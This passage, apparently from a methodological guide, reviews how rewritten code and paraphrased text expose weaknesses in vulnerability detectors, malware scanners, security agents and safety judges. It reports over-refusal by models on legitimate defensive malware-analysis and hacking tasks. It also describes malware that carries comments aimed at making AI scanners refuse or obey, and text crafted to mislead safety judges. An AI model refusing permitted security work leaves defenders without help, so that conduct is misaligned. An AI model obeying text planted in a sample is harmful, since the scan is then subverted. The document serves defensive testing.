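A validity check shows that the rewriting preserved the label, but the seed's label may already have been wrong. Risse and Böhme took many of their seeds from Devign, a collection of C functions from two open-source projects. They read 100 functions labelled vulnerable in Devign, found a flaw in 68 and none in 23, and could not decide on the other nine within ten minutes each. If a detector flags one of the 23 and passes its variant, the test records a miss, although the detector's mistake was flagging the seed. Risse and Böhme expect comparisons between original and transformed code to remain valid despite such errors, because both versions share them.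 This is reasonable for averages, but anyone studying individual misses should first check the seeds' labels.

Meng and colleagues, who re-signed Android apps in the experiment described in the first section, also made changes that don't preserve behaviour, such as removing an app's certificate. Android won't install an app without a valid certificate, so the app is harmless until someone signs it again. One scanner dropped 90.4% of its "malicious" verdicts on unsigned apps but only about a quarter on re-signed ones, probably because it first checks whether the app has a valid signature. Treating the unsigned apps as malicious variants would penalise the scanner for a sensible rule.

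### Did the rewriting change the verdict?

Any edit to an Android app changes the file's hash and breaks its signature. Earlier studies of obfuscation therefore could not show whether scanners had failed because of the obfuscation or because of these side effects. Meng and colleagues used re-signing alone as a baseline to separate the two. They made about 179,000 altered apps from 23,184 originals and collected 971,000 scan reports over 30 days.

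The baseline, re-signing alone, changes how some large losses should be interpreted. One scanner lost 99.9% of its detections on packed apps, but it had already lost 97.7% on apps that were only re-signed, so the test shows almost nothing about how that scanner handles packing. Another scanner lost 99.3% after packing but only 6.6% after re-signing, so packing explains most of its loss.

The same correction weakens the paper's evidence that scanners use apps' configuration entries. Removing these entries reduced the number of scanners that flagged an app by 23.5% on average. But each altered app also had a new certificate, and in the re-signing experiment a new certificate alone reduced the number by 18.5%. The two experiments did not use exactly the same apps, but most of the drop probably came from the certificate.

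Comparing several minimal changes can suggest which property a scanner uses. One scanner lost 78.6% of its detections whether the app was unsigned, signed with a public certificate or signed with a new one, so it probably relies heavily on the hash of the whole file. Another lost 2.1% with the public certificate and 97.7% with the new one, so it evidently relies on the certificate. These explanations don't cover every seed, since the first scanner, despite its overall losses, still recognised 98.7% of the samples from one malware family.

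Rewriting source code can have side effects, because the tool may also change the layout. *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (Li, Qi and colleagues, 2025) found that removing line breaks alone reduced the performance of the model PDBERT by about 6.9%. PDBERT was trained on code with line breaks, so a tester who removed them would measure the mismatch in formatting as well as the effect of the rewriting.

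Some detectors change their verdicts so often that no single feature is a good explanation. Hort and colleagues applied the 16 rules that had passed their audit to the 2,732 functions in Devign's test set. Two models, VulBERTa and PLBART, changed their predictions in 49% of cases, in both directions. A detector that answered at random would change its answer at most half the time.

Risse and Böhme tested the same two models on Devign with other transformations, and average accuracy fell by only about two percentage points. Part of the contrast may come from the different transformations and training. Changes in opposite directions also cancel out in an accuracy score. And the rewriting had little recognition to disrupt, because the two models started at about 64% and 63% accuracy, while calling every function harmless would have given about 54%.

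### Would recognising the behaviour guarantee the same verdict?

Suppose a toy detector looks for programs that add up prices. It gives a program 0.5 points for an addition inside a loop and 0.4 for a variable called `total`, and flags any program with at least 0.7 points. A seed with both features scores 0.9. Renaming the variable lowers the score to 0.5, so the detector misses the variant.

This detector recognises addition and gives it more weight than the name, yet it fails the test. The failure shows that the detector needed the name to flag this seed, not that it ignores what the program does. With a threshold of 0.45, it would flag both versions but not a program that uses the name `total` without adding anything. A detector can therefore recognise a behaviour but give it too little weight to determine the verdict. Recognition can also fail for reasons unrelated to the features a detector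 has learned.

#### Code beyond the length limit

Many small language models used as vulnerability detectors read only the first 512 tokens of a function. Li, Qi and colleagues examined 5,480 pairs of vulnerable functions and their repaired versions, and found that in 1,473 pairs (27%) the first 512 tokens were identical. Such a model must give both versions the same verdict, so one verdict is wrong. Even if it classified every other function correctly, its accuracy on the pairs could not exceed 1 − 0.269/2, or 86.6%. When the researchers shortened the functions to the lines most likely to matter, performance improved by an average of 4%.

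A rewrite that adds code can push the flaw past the detector's input length limit, but truncation does not explain failures on code that still fits. Such failures can be common. In *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection*, Mamba's answer changed from right to wrong for 65.0% of the OJClone inputs that stayed within its limit.

Rewriting can also move code past the limit without adding much. One of the four transformations that Li, Qi and colleagues tested negates a condition and exchanges the two branches:

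```c
if (n > 0) show(n); else stop();
```

becomes

```c
if (!(n > 0)) stop(); else show(n);
```

The other three split compound conditions, converted loops and reversed comparisons. The researchers changed one place at a time and made 48,182 variants from 23,144 functions. Negating conditions lowered performance by an average of 15.8%, while splitting compound conditions lowered it by 1.3%.

The researchers suggest that exchanging branches puts unrelated code between related parts, which makes the flow of data harder to follow. They did not test this, and at least two other explanations are possible. In a long function, the exchange may move the flawed line past the limit. The variants also came from a different mix of functions than the original test set, because each function appears once for every suitable place it contains, and functions with none are left out. Functions with many branches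 may be harder to judge.

UniXcoder also has a limit of 512 tokens, but its performance fell by an average of only 0.1% over the four transformations. This counts against both alternatives, because neither the limit nor the mix of functions was enough to cause a large loss in that model. Comparing each variant with its own seed would rule out the effect of the mix for the other models too.

#### A shifted threshold

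Li, Qi and colleagues also replaced every variable name, parameter name and text string with a neutral label such as `VAR0`. The models then raised fewer false alarms but missed more flaws. Balanced accuracy, the average of the detection rate and the share of harmless functions passed, fell by only 1%. Raising the threshold would produce the same pattern. The names and strings evidently affected the scores, but the models distinguished vulnerable from harmless functions almost as well without them.

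Lekssays, Mouhcine and colleagues (2025), in *LLMxCPG*, provide an example of the opposite shift. Their detector uses one language model to extract the lines that bear on a possible flaw and another to classify this extract, called a slice. They tested it with four of the transformations from Risse and Böhme. For the 40 vulnerable and 40 harmless functions from the PrimeVul collection, their published rates imply these counts:

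| Version of the code | Vulnerable functions flagged | Harmless functions flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, or with comments removed | 18 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 62.1% |
| Parameters renamed | 19 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 64.4% |
| Unexecuted code inserted | 13 of 40 | 0 of 40 | 49.1% |
| Code moved into a separate function | 27 of 40 | 13 of 40 | 67.5% |

Moving the code into a separate function raised recall from 45% to 67.5% and also improved F1. But precision fell from 100% to 67.5%, and accuracy from 72.5% to 67.5%. The detector flagged nine more vulnerable functions and 13 more harmless ones, so it had become more willing to raise an alarm rather than better at finding flaws. (The paper says that it became "more conservative", which is the wrong way round.)

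On another collection, SVEN, inserting unexecuted code lowered recall from 95.3% to 62.8% but raised accuracy from 60.2% to 62.2%. In a test set with equal numbers of vulnerable and harmless programs, the share of programs flagged is recall / (2 × precision). By this formula, the detector flagged about 85% of the original programs and 50% of the rewritten ones, so much of its high recall had come from flagging most programs, whether or not they were vulnerable.

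Lekssays and colleagues had already found that different collections of unmodified code needed different thresholds, from 0.594 for PrimeVul to 0.193 for a collection of whole projects. They chose each threshold with just 20 examples. If the source of the code can shift the scores that much, rewriting the code may shift them too. Verdicts alone don't show whether a detector still ranks vulnerable code above harmless code after such a shift. To check, a tester needs the scores for variants of both vulnerable and harmless seeds. The SCT researchers used such scores to identify a detector whose F1 fell sharply while its ranking held.

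#### Unfamiliar code

A detector that uses sound methods to find flaws in ordinary code may still fail on code unlike any it has seen. Zhu and colleagues object that most robustness tests use hand-made edits that ignore the surrounding program. These edits often leave recognisable patterns, which a cleaning step could remove.

Risse and Böhme anticipated part of this objection. They measured the naturalness of their rewritten code by how well a language model could predict it, and found it no less natural than the original. They also concede that simple preprocessing could undo some of their transformations. In their view, the particular edits matter little because a tester can always substitute others to check whether a model depends on irrelevant features.

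A detector's failure on an unusual variant can show that it depends on something irrelevant, but not how often this will cause a miss in ordinary use. For a detector of accidental flaws, such a failure is therefore a reason to test natural rewrites as well.

### Which feature did the detector use?

An explanation is more convincing if it predicts which detectors will fail under which transformations. *Fool Me If You Can* tested six models that compare compiled functions, using eight transformations and 9,565 variants of 620 programs. One model, BinShot, reads a function as a sequence of instructions, and reordering blocks of code cut its recall from 0.972 to 0.036. Genius and Gemini use the control-flow graph, a map of which blocks can run after which. Reordering blocks leaves this map essentially unchanged, and each model's recall fell by less than 0.05.

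The pattern reversed with a compiler tool that rearranges the control flow itself. Genius lost 0.673 of its recall and Gemini 0.611, while BinShot was fairly robust. Each model failed when the transformation changed the kind of information that model uses. If the variants had simply been broken or strange, all three models should have performed worse under both changes.

A smaller comparison supports the same explanation. Adding instructions with no net effect to the first block of a function hardly affected Genius and Gemini. Adding instructions that never run did reduce their performance, because the jump that skips them creates a new block and so changes the graph.

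It is more informative to conclude that Genius depends on the shape of the control-flow graph than that it relies on "surface features", which is a poor name for what these models use. A control-flow graph has more to do with behaviour than the order of blocks in a file does, but a programmer can still change the graph without changing the program's results.

A transformation can mislead a detector by adding something as well as by removing something. Risse and Böhme point out both possibilities, and their results separate the two for code comments. Removing all comments reduced accuracy by about one percentage point or less, so the models relied little on them. Adding code from the training set as comments reduced accuracy by 2.1 to 11.5 points, depending on the model.

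The false-positive tests in *Fool Me If You Can* show the same effect more strongly. The researchers chose ten target functions and, guided by BinShot's scores, added instructions that never run to thousands of unrelated functions. With up to 20 added instructions, BinShot classified between 61% and 98% of the altered functions as similar to the target, depending on the target. With up to 100, it classified at least 98.9% as similar. Code that never runs cannot make two functions behave alike, so BinShot's results must have depended on the code's form.

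The other five models did not all share this weakness. When the researchers tested them on functions altered to deceive BinShot, Genius rejected the false matches at least 94% of the time for every target. Trex, which is built on the same kind of language model as BinShot, did worse for most targets, and its accuracy fell to 68.3% for one. A failure in one detector therefore only suggests that another might fail in the same way, even if the two have similar designs.

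The researchers also used two explanation tools to estimate how much each instruction contributed to BinShot's output. After the alteration, most contributions were close to zero. The search stopped as soon as it produced a false match, so it selected functions that had only just crossed the threshold, and the researchers suspect that this explains the pattern. The low contributions therefore may not mean that BinShot had stopped relying on the important instructions. The researchers also warn that such tools can give conflicting results.

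Retraining on variants doesn't identify the feature either, even if it removes the failures, because the detector may have learned to recognise the flaw or only to tolerate those edits. In Risse and Böhme's retraining experiments, which used models that are small by current standards, the gains from training on one transformation did not carry over to others. Training on a random mixture that excluded the tested transformation recovered part of the loss on Devign, but the mixture included some similar transformations, so this recovery may also reflect familiarity with the edits.

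### What a pass shows

A pass shows that the detector tolerated the variants tested. UniXcoder was the most robust model in the 2025 study, which used four changes to conditions, loops and comparisons. But in the earlier tests by Risse and Böhme, it lost 4.3 points of accuracy on Devign, more than any of the other five models, and was unusually sensitive to an added comment. The two teams trained it on different data, which may explain some of the difference. Still, no one could have predicted either result from the other.

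Even a detector's pass on one kind of transformation may depend on how the tester implemented that transformation. *Auto-SPT* created five new implementations of each of four existing transformations and found that they disturbed clone detectors more than the earlier versions did.

A test's design can guarantee a pass. Removing comments had no effect on *LLMxCPG* because its slices never contain comments. The researchers applied the other transformations to finished slices, not to the original programs, so they did not test whether the first language model could still extract the right lines from rewritten code. Most of the errors in a sample of 25 wrong verdicts on unmodified code had begun at that extraction stage. The model had searched for the wrong kind of flaw in 40% of cases and omitted essential context in another 32%.

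A pass is most informative when the transformation removes a feature that the tester had reason to think the detector relied on. If a detector performs equally well after every name has changed, it does not need the original names, but it may still rely on some other irrelevant feature that the transformation did not change.

### An experiment that separates the explanations

Simple controls can rule out several rival explanations:

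| Possible explanation | Extra test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's answers vary | Run the unchanged seed again | The verdict changes without any rewriting |
| The tools caused the change | Rebuild, reformat or re-sign the seed without applying the transformation | The detector misses this version too |
| The flaw lies past the length limit | Make the same edit but keep the relevant code within the limit | The detector flags the variant again |
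| The threshold no longer fits | Compare scores for variants of malicious and harmless seeds | The ranking holds although the scores have shifted |

The tester should run these controls on a random sample of seeds as well as on the failures. If a detector's answers vary from run to run, some of its misses will disappear on a second attempt whatever the tester changes.

To find out whether the detector uses a suspected feature instead of the relevant behaviour, the tester has to vary both independently. In the price example, the feature is the name `total` and the behaviour is addition. A variant test changes the name and keeps the addition. The missing half of the experiment keeps the name and removes the addition:

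```python
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total = price
```

This program ends with the last price instead of the sum. The table shows how three detectors would respond to the four combinations. The third is the toy detector with its threshold at 0.7.

| Program | Recognises addition | Looks only for the name | Needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds prices, uses `total` | flags | flags | flags |
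| Adds prices, uses `s` | flags | passes | passes |
| Keeps the last price, uses `total` | passes | flags | passes |
| Keeps the last price, uses `s` | passes | passes | passes |

The first two rows are an ordinary variant test. The detector that looks only for the name and the detector that needs both fail it in the same way, so only the third row distinguishes them.

The equivalent of the third row for a vulnerability detector is a repaired function that otherwise looks the same. Risse and Böhme assembled about 13,100 vulnerable functions from Devign together with their repaired versions. Their six models, trained on ordinary data, had an average accuracy of 65.7% on the usual test set but only 43.4% on these pairs. A detector unaffected by the repairs would classify both versions the same way and score exactly 50%, so an average below 50% means the models flagged repaired functions more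 often than vulnerable ones.

The length limit and the labelling errors do not explain this result by themselves, because both move the average towards 50%, not below it. If a repair lies past the limit, the model sees two identical versions and scores 50% on that pair. If the original function was never vulnerable, a perfect detector would label both versions safe and also score 50%. Rewriting had lowered the same models' accuracy by only 2.5 points on average, so a variant test alone would have made them look fairly robust, even though they could not tell a flaw from its repair.

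## Detectors built on language models, and inputs made of text

A language model reads a program as text. A compiler discards comments and treats most variable names as arbitrary labels, but a model receives both along with the code that runs. Here is the price example with a false comment:

```python
# Finds the highest price in the list
total = 0
for price in prices:
    total = total + price
```

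The program still adds up the prices. A sandbox would record the same behaviour with or without the comment, but a language model may base its answer partly on the comment.

Many of these detectors are agents, in which a model repeatedly opens files, searches them and sometimes runs code before it answers. The software that lets the model do this, called a harness, can matter as much as the model. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol succeeded in 53.3% of its attempts to find vulnerabilities in the original code with the Codex harness, 30.0% with Claude Code and 20.0% with DeepSeek Harness. A test result therefore applies to one combination of model, harness, instructions and budget, and the tester has to keep all four the same for seeds and variants.

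### Answers that vary between runs

Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same file can get different verdicts on different runs. Suppose a detector flags a seed in 80% of runs, and a rewrite doesn't change that rate. If the tester runs the seed and the variant once each, the verdicts will differ 2 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 32% of the time. In half of those cases the detector flags the seed and misses the variant, which looks like a failure caused by the rewrite.

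A tester can handle this by running both versions several times and comparing how often the detector flags each. If the product combines several runs into one verdict, the tester should use the same rule. If each run has an 80% chance of flagging a file, then over three independent runs, at least one flags it 99.2% of the time, a majority 89.6% of the time, and all three 51.2% of the time. Flagging a file after any one alarm gives the highest detection rate, but it would also raise a false-positive rate of 1% per run to almost 3%.

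More runs give a better estimate for the files in the suite but not for other files. Zhu and colleagues repeated part of their test up to nine times. The agent's average success on the original code stayed between 62% and 65%, and the gap between original and rewritten code stayed between 32.8 and 34.8 points, so their usual three runs were enough to measure the average on those tasks. Results on individual tasks may have been less steady.

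### Refusals and the GuardBreaker case

A language model can also decline to answer. In September 2026, the antivirus company ESET published *GuardBreaker*, an article about a malicious script. UAC-0099, a group that ESET considers aligned with Russia, had used the script against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment that did not affect its behaviour but made a request that language models are known to refuse. ESET concluded that the comment was meant to make an AI code scanner stop before it reached the malicious part of the file.

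The comment is evidence of what the attackers intended, but not evidence that the technique worked. BugsToday's *Russian Malware Is Trying to Attack Your AI Security Analyst* (2026) points out that public reporting names no model or product that it defeated.

Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, examined 84 malware samples, collected between January 2025 and July 2026, that contain text addressed to AI tools. The most effective techniques changed the outcome in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs. If each run independently had that chance, a tester would see no effect 65% of the time with one run, but only 12% of the time with five. Fetterman also notes that the text has to be readable to work, so a defender can always search for it. He advises developers to build systems that treat text inside a sample as evidence and never as an instruction.

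GuardBreaker shows that a model's refusal should never be scored as a finding that the file is clean. If a scanner reports "no threat found" on a malicious file because its model refused to read it, the scoring rule given earlier counts that as a miss. To find out whether a comment causes refusals, the tester can compare three versions of a seed: the original, one with an ordinary comment of the same length, and one with the comment under test. Harmless seeds need the same comparison, because a scanner that escalates every file with an odd comment could overwhelm its analysts.

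Refusals can also make a capable system look incapable. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) gave language models 39 hacking challenges and 31 questions about past security incidents, running each three times. GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded in only 9.4% of the hacking runs, but it refused 106 of the 117 and solved the other 11. It refused none of the 93 runs on the incident questions and earned 91.4% of the available points. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 hacking runs and scored zero, yet earned 88.4% of the points on the incident questions. A score that counts refusals as failures correctly describes what a user would get, but the tester also needs the number of refusals to tell whether a low score reflects refusal or inability.

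The wording of a request can also affect whether a model refuses it. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,390 requests that students had made to language models while defending computers in a competition. The models refused 12.2% of all requests and 34.3% of those about malware analysis. They refused more often when the student mentioned being authorised (21.8%) than when the student did not (11.6%), although the two groups of requests may have differed in other ways. The models date from 2024, so these rates are weak evidence of how often current models refuse, but the study shows why a tester should use the product's real instructions.

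Both studies counted refusals by searching the answers for typical phrases, which can miss a vague answer or mistake a harmless apology for a refusal. A tester can reduce these errors by requiring the detector to answer "malicious", "harmless" or "cannot judge" in a fixed format, and recording anything else as no verdict.

### Evolve-CTF: 24 versions of each challenge

*Capture the Flags* (Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues, 2026) tests how rewriting code affects agents that solve security challenges. In a capture-the-flag challenge (CTF), the player receives a program with a deliberate weakness and has to exploit it to recover a secret text, the flag. Like detection, this requires an agent to understand code that may have been rewritten.

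The Evolve-CTF tool starts from a challenge written in Python. It can rename everything the programmer named, then insert loops, conditionals, functions or comments that do nothing, or a mixture of all four. It can then apply a ready-made obfuscation program that renames identifiers, encrypts text strings and compresses the code. Renaming and obfuscation are optional, and there are six choices for insertion (including none), so each challenge has 2 × 6 × 2 = 24 versions. They form a tree in which each version differs from its parent by one step, so comparing the two isolates the effect of that step. The tool runs the known solution on each version to confirm that it still works.

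The researchers used 16 challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from Intercode, both public collections. They chose challenges that earlier models could reliably solve, just as a variant test starts from seeds the detector flags. They tested nine models released between June and December 2025, four of them at two levels of reasoning, which gives 13 configurations. They ran each configuration five times on each version of a challenge. Each run allowed up to three attempts to submit the flag and was limited to 200,000 tokens. Every percentage in the table therefore comes from 16 × 13 × 5 = 1,040 runs.

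| Inserted code | Nothing else | Renamed | Obfuscated | Renamed and obfuscated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.0% | 97.3% | 28.4% | 27.1% |
| Comments | 97.0% | 96.1% | 28.8% | 27.4% |
| Conditionals | 95.1% | 91.0% | 22.9% | 24.5% |
| Functions | 94.3% | 89.4% | 24.4% | 23.6% |
| Loops | 88.5% | 81.2% | 24.6% | 25.1% |
| All four | 64.0% | 55.7% | 24.7% | 24.2% |

Renaming alone lowered performance by 0.7 points, and misleading or meaningless comments lowered it by 1.0. But renaming lowered performance by 7.3 points in programs with inserted loops and by 8.3 in programs with all four insertions. Evidently the original names helped the agents most when there was a lot of irrelevant code to sort through, which a test of renaming alone would not have revealed.

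The mixture of insertions shows a similar effect. The four kinds caused drops totalling 17.1 points when applied separately, but a drop of 34.0 points when combined. The tool inserted less of each kind in the combined version to keep the total size comparable.

The success rates in the table overstate how well the agents handled obfuscated code. In three of the 16 challenges, the agent only had to run the supplied program to get the flag, and nearly all the agents solved these however heavily the tool had rewritten the program. These three challenges add about 19 percentage points to every rate. On the other 13, the agents therefore succeeded on obfuscated code only about 12% of the time.

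The agents reached the token limit in 97.9% of failed runs and used up their three attempts on wrong flags in only 1.1%. They made 8,776 tool calls on the versions with all four insertions, compared with 4,440 on the originals. Rewriting mainly made the work longer. A higher token limit might have prevented some of the failures, but more reasoning made little difference.

### Changes taken from real commits

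Zhu and colleagues first took vulnerabilities that an agent had found and, for each one, gave the agent the versions immediately before and after in the project's history, which contained the same flaw. The results often changed from one version to the next. In one networking library, the agent found the flaw in one version but missed it in the next, where a programmer had moved a few lines into a helper function. A single reversal like this could be chance, so they then ran a controlled test.

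To obtain realistic transformations, they collected them from commits, the individual changes that programmers save to a project:

1. From a public collection of 702,062 commits, they selected 2,047 that changed at least ten lines of C or C++. A language model described the pattern of each change, such as moving repeated clean-up code into a shared function.
2. They grouped the descriptions into 48 transformations, of which 25 change the code's structure, 15 its robustness and eight its performance. They tested the 21 most common.
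3. A language model applied each transformation to whole codebases without knowing where the flaw was.
4. They rebuilt each codebase and ran its own tests. They also fuzzed the original for 48 hours and checked that the rewritten version gave the same outputs on the resulting inputs. Finally, they replayed a known trigger to confirm that the flaw was still there.

These checks are unusually thorough, but they missed some changes in behaviour. The researchers read 63 of the rewrites line by line and found that 58 were equivalent to the original and five handled missing values differently. In one case, a missing name that had crashed the original program led to a default setting instead. Those five fail the strict standard of identical output, though they still contained the flaw under test.

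The agents had to produce an input that triggers the flaw, using only the source code. GPT-5.6 Sol with Codex succeeded in 63.3% of runs on the original code. Its success rate averaged 36.8% over the 21 natural transformations and 45.0% over six synthetic ones. The synthetic transformations were removing comments, reformatting, renaming, converting `if` chains to `switch` statements, inserting dead code and replacing loops with recursion. Combining three natural transformations reduced success to 20.0%. Across all nine combinations of model and harness, success fell by an average of 13.7 percentage points under natural transformations and 5.9 under synthetic ones.

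The size of a change did not predict its effect well. The most damaging transformation, which replaces manual memory management with automatic management, altered a median of 368 lines. Another, which renames functions but keeps the old names as aliases, altered 7,215 lines and did less damage. A few transformations helped. Adding locks around shared data, for example, raised Claude Sonnet 5's success from 16.7% to 26.7%, but lowered GPT-5.6 Sol's to 30.0%.

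The main weakness of the study is its size. It appears to have used ten tasks with three runs each, since 63.3% is 19 out of 30, and it tried no transformation on more than 18 codebases. The researchers report that the losses are statistically significant, but their calculation treats the nine combinations of model and harness as the sample, so it shows that the effect is consistent across agents on these tasks, not that it would hold for other programs. They also chose tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol had already solved, which could have biased the results. When they picked eight more tasks at random, the same agent's success still fell from 66.7% to 36.6%. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, though eight tasks is a small sample.

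### Why the two studies disagree about simple changes

Honarvar and colleagues conclude that agents are highly robust to renaming. In the other study, renaming alone cut GPT-5.6 Sol's success from 63.3% to 30.0%, which is worse than the average natural transformation. The models tested by Honarvar and colleagues were older, so better models are not the reason for their more favourable result. The tests differed in several other ways:

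| | Honarvar and colleagues | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Programs | Short Python challenges | Whole C and C++ codebases |
| Could the agent run the program? | Yes | No |
| New names | Random words and strings | Misleading names chosen to fit the context |
| Success on original code | 98.0% | 63.3% |
| Success after renaming | 97.3% | 30.0% |
| Usual reason for failure | Ran out of tokens | Submitted an input that triggered nothing |

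Zhu and colleagues found direct evidence that the choice of names matters. They also applied five of the synthetic transformations with fixed rules instead of a language model, and four had about the same effect as before. Only renaming differed, which they attribute to the language model having chosen more misleading names. A plausible but false name can send the agent to the wrong part of the code, while a name like `v0` just gives no information.

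Being able to run the program probably also matters. An agent that doubts what a function does can call it and check the result, whatever the function is named. This would also explain the different kinds of failure, because an agent that can test its ideas keeps working until the budget runs out, while one that cannot may submit a wrong answer without knowing it. Neither study varied this condition separately. Repeating the renaming test on the C and C++ codebases, with and without permission to run them, would help show whether it matters.

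Some damage may also have gone unnoticed because the challenges were easy. If an agent can solve a problem easily, a rewrite can make its work harder without making it fail. In Evolve-CTF, tool calls doubled on versions where most runs still succeeded, which suggests that this happened.

Damage from synthetic changes was also easier to undo. Zhu and colleagues told the agent which transformation they had used and let it rewrite the code before looking for the flaw. It recovered an average of 25.9 points on synthetic changes but only 3.5 on natural ones. A developer whose detector does badly on renamed code can therefore try giving the variables sensible names first, but changes in structure may have no such easy fix.

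### Invariance tests for messages

Phishing filters and harmful-content classifiers judge messages, which cannot be compiled or run, so the tester rewrites a message without changing its meaning and checks that the verdict stays the same. This is called an invariance test, and it is the text equivalent of a variant test on code. Typical transformations change the greeting, formality, layout or sentence order.

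A classifier can pass such a test without understanding the message. Consider three short emails:

| Email | Correct label | Filter that looks for "password" | Filter that looks for "send me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Please send me your password so that I can repair your account. | Phishing | flags | flags |
| I need your password to repair your account, so please reply with it. | Phishing | flags | passes |
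| Never reply to anyone who writes "send me your password". | Harmless | flags | flags |

The second email paraphrases the first. The filter that looks for "send me" labels the two differently, which exposes its flaw, but the filter that looks for "password" gives both the same label. Only the third email, which uses much the same words to mean something different, shows that the "password" filter is also wrong. A suite of messages, like a suite of programs, therefore needs pairs whose label should change as well as pairs whose label should stay the same. The tester can report the share of groups in which the detector labels every message correctly.

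An email's label often depends on more than its wording. A request to confirm an address may be genuine if the link leads to the company's own site and phishing if it leads elsewhere. The tester should therefore leave the sender, links and attachments unchanged in an invariance test. Changing only the link's destination is a good way to make a pair of emails whose labels should differ.

For harmful content, the correct label can also depend on the policy the classifier is supposed to apply. The same text may reasonably get different verdicts on a medical forum and a children's website. *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not* (2026) reports that language models used as safety judges mostly keep to their own boundary between safe and unsafe, even when their instructions set a different one. If a tester changed only the policy and counted unchanged verdicts as successes, such a judge would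 look stable, although some of those verdicts should have changed.

### Checking that a paraphrase keeps its meaning and label

Most testers ask a language model to write the paraphrases, but the model may drop a condition, soften a threat or turn an instruction into a description. Before generating any paraphrases, the tester should list what the label depends on. For a phishing email, this might be who is asking, what they want and what they say will happen if the reader does not comply.

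*Guarding the Meaning* (Pinneri and Louizos, 2025) used a small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, to paraphrase each text and then judge whether the paraphrase meant the same. On a standard collection of sentence pairs, more than 90% of the pairs that the model rated as highly similar really were. Even a few wrong acceptances can distort the results if the score depends on the worst paraphrase of each text. If 5% of accepted paraphrases had changed their meaning and each text had ten, about 40% of the texts would have at least one bad paraphrase. Using the same model to write and judge the paraphrases adds to the risk, since it may miss its own typical mistakes.

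*Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) used a stronger check. A language model rewrote 100 texts in each of three styles, and people then labelled the new versions without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones for 99% of the texts in one style and all of them in the other two. By the formula in the section on preserved behaviour, the true error rate could still be as high as 3% after perfect agreement on 100 texts.

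This check confirms the label but not the full meaning. Confirming the label is enough to measure misses and false positives. A tester who uses human labels should also include some texts whose meaning the tester has deliberately changed. If the labellers do not notice the changes, their agreement on the other texts is weak evidence.

### Safety judges under changes of style

A safety judge is a classifier, usually a language model, that decides whether another model's answer is harmful. Developers use such judges both to block harmful answers and to measure how often their models produce them. Eiras and colleagues tested four judges on 50 harmful and 50 harmless answers. Rewriting the answers as bullet points slightly improved the accuracy of all four. Rewriting them as stories had the largest effect on misses:

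| Judge | Harmful answers missed: original | Harmful answers missed: story | Harmless answers flagged: original | Harmless answers flagged: story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 6 of 50 | 18 of 50 | 11 of 50 | 7 of 50 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 of 50 | 35 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 2 of 50 |
| LLaMA Guard | 2 of 50 | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 9 of 50 |
| WildGuard | 1 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 6 of 50 | 3 of 50 |

The miss rate of the HarmBench judge rose from 12% to 36%. Three of the four judges missed more harmful answers and flagged fewer harmless ones, as they would if their thresholds had shifted. But accuracy fell for all four, so for those three the additional misses outnumbered the false alarms they avoided.

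The researchers gave no error bars because they had removed the randomness from the judges' verdicts, but the results still depend on which 100 answers they used. WildGuard missed five more harmful answers when they were in story form. Even if none of its verdicts on harmful answers changed in the other direction, all five changes would go the same way by chance about 6% of the time. HarmBench's increase of 12 is too large to dismiss as chance.

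In a separate adaptive test, the researchers added text to the answers to mislead the judges. This raised WildGuard's miss rate from 2% to as much as 100%, although WildGuard had the highest accuracy on the original answers and was fairly robust to changes of style.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared the verdicts of safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that the judges' accuracy often fell close to chance when the type of attack, the model that wrote the answer or the subject changed. The sample contained only answers that another automatic judge had already called harmful, so it was probably harder to judge than an ordinary sample.

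Pinneri and Louizos measured consistency instead of accuracy. They gave six safety classifiers a set of answers and their paraphrases, and counted how often at least one paraphrase reversed the verdict. This happened for less than 1% of the answers that a classifier had confidently called safe, but for between 36% and 75% of those it had confidently called unsafe, depending on the classifier. The paper grouped answers by the classifier's verdict, not their true label, so some reversals may have corrected a false alarm. In one example, a classifier rated a polite refusal to answer as safe in one wording and unsafe in another.

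The researchers then trained the classifiers to give all paraphrases of an answer the same score. When they used the average score as the target, the verdicts became much more consistent, but mainly because the classifiers rated more answers as safe, and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell. A more cautious target avoided this. For the larger version of LLaMA Guard, it reduced the average rate of reversals from 44.5% to 24.7% and raised accuracy from 72.5% to 74.5%.

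The paper concludes that the improvement extends to styles absent from training, such as legal jargon. For two of the larger classifiers, reversals of confident "unsafe" verdicts became rarer, but reversals of confident "safe" verdicts rose from 6.5% to 10.0% for LLaMA Guard and from 18.9% to 26.9% for Granite Guardian.

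## Making variant tests part of routine assessment

Testing a malware detector with variants means making new malicious files, and the antivirus industry has argued for decades about whether testers should do that. A company that wants to run such tests regularly has to decide first whether to allow this, and then who runs which test, how often, and what happens when a detector fails.

### The dispute over making samples

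AMTSO's *Issues Involved in the “Creation” of Samples for Testing* (2016), which the organisation first adopted in October 2009, presents both sides of the argument as a debate. AMTSO warns that it does not necessarily support the arguments it prints.

The first disagreement is over what counts as creating malware. One side counts any change to a file. The other defines malware by what it does, so putting a sample in an archive, compressing it with a packer or changing a few unused bytes does not create new malware. Both sides agree that writing a new program is creation, even if it uses only known techniques, and that a packer creates something new if it adds a function, such as protection against debugging.

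By the second definition, a variant that meets the strict standard of identical output is not new malware, but one that meets only the 2004 condition may be, because that condition allows it to do more than its seed. Variants of self-copying seeds are harder to classify, because a repacked virus spreads in repacked form and so amounts to a new strain.

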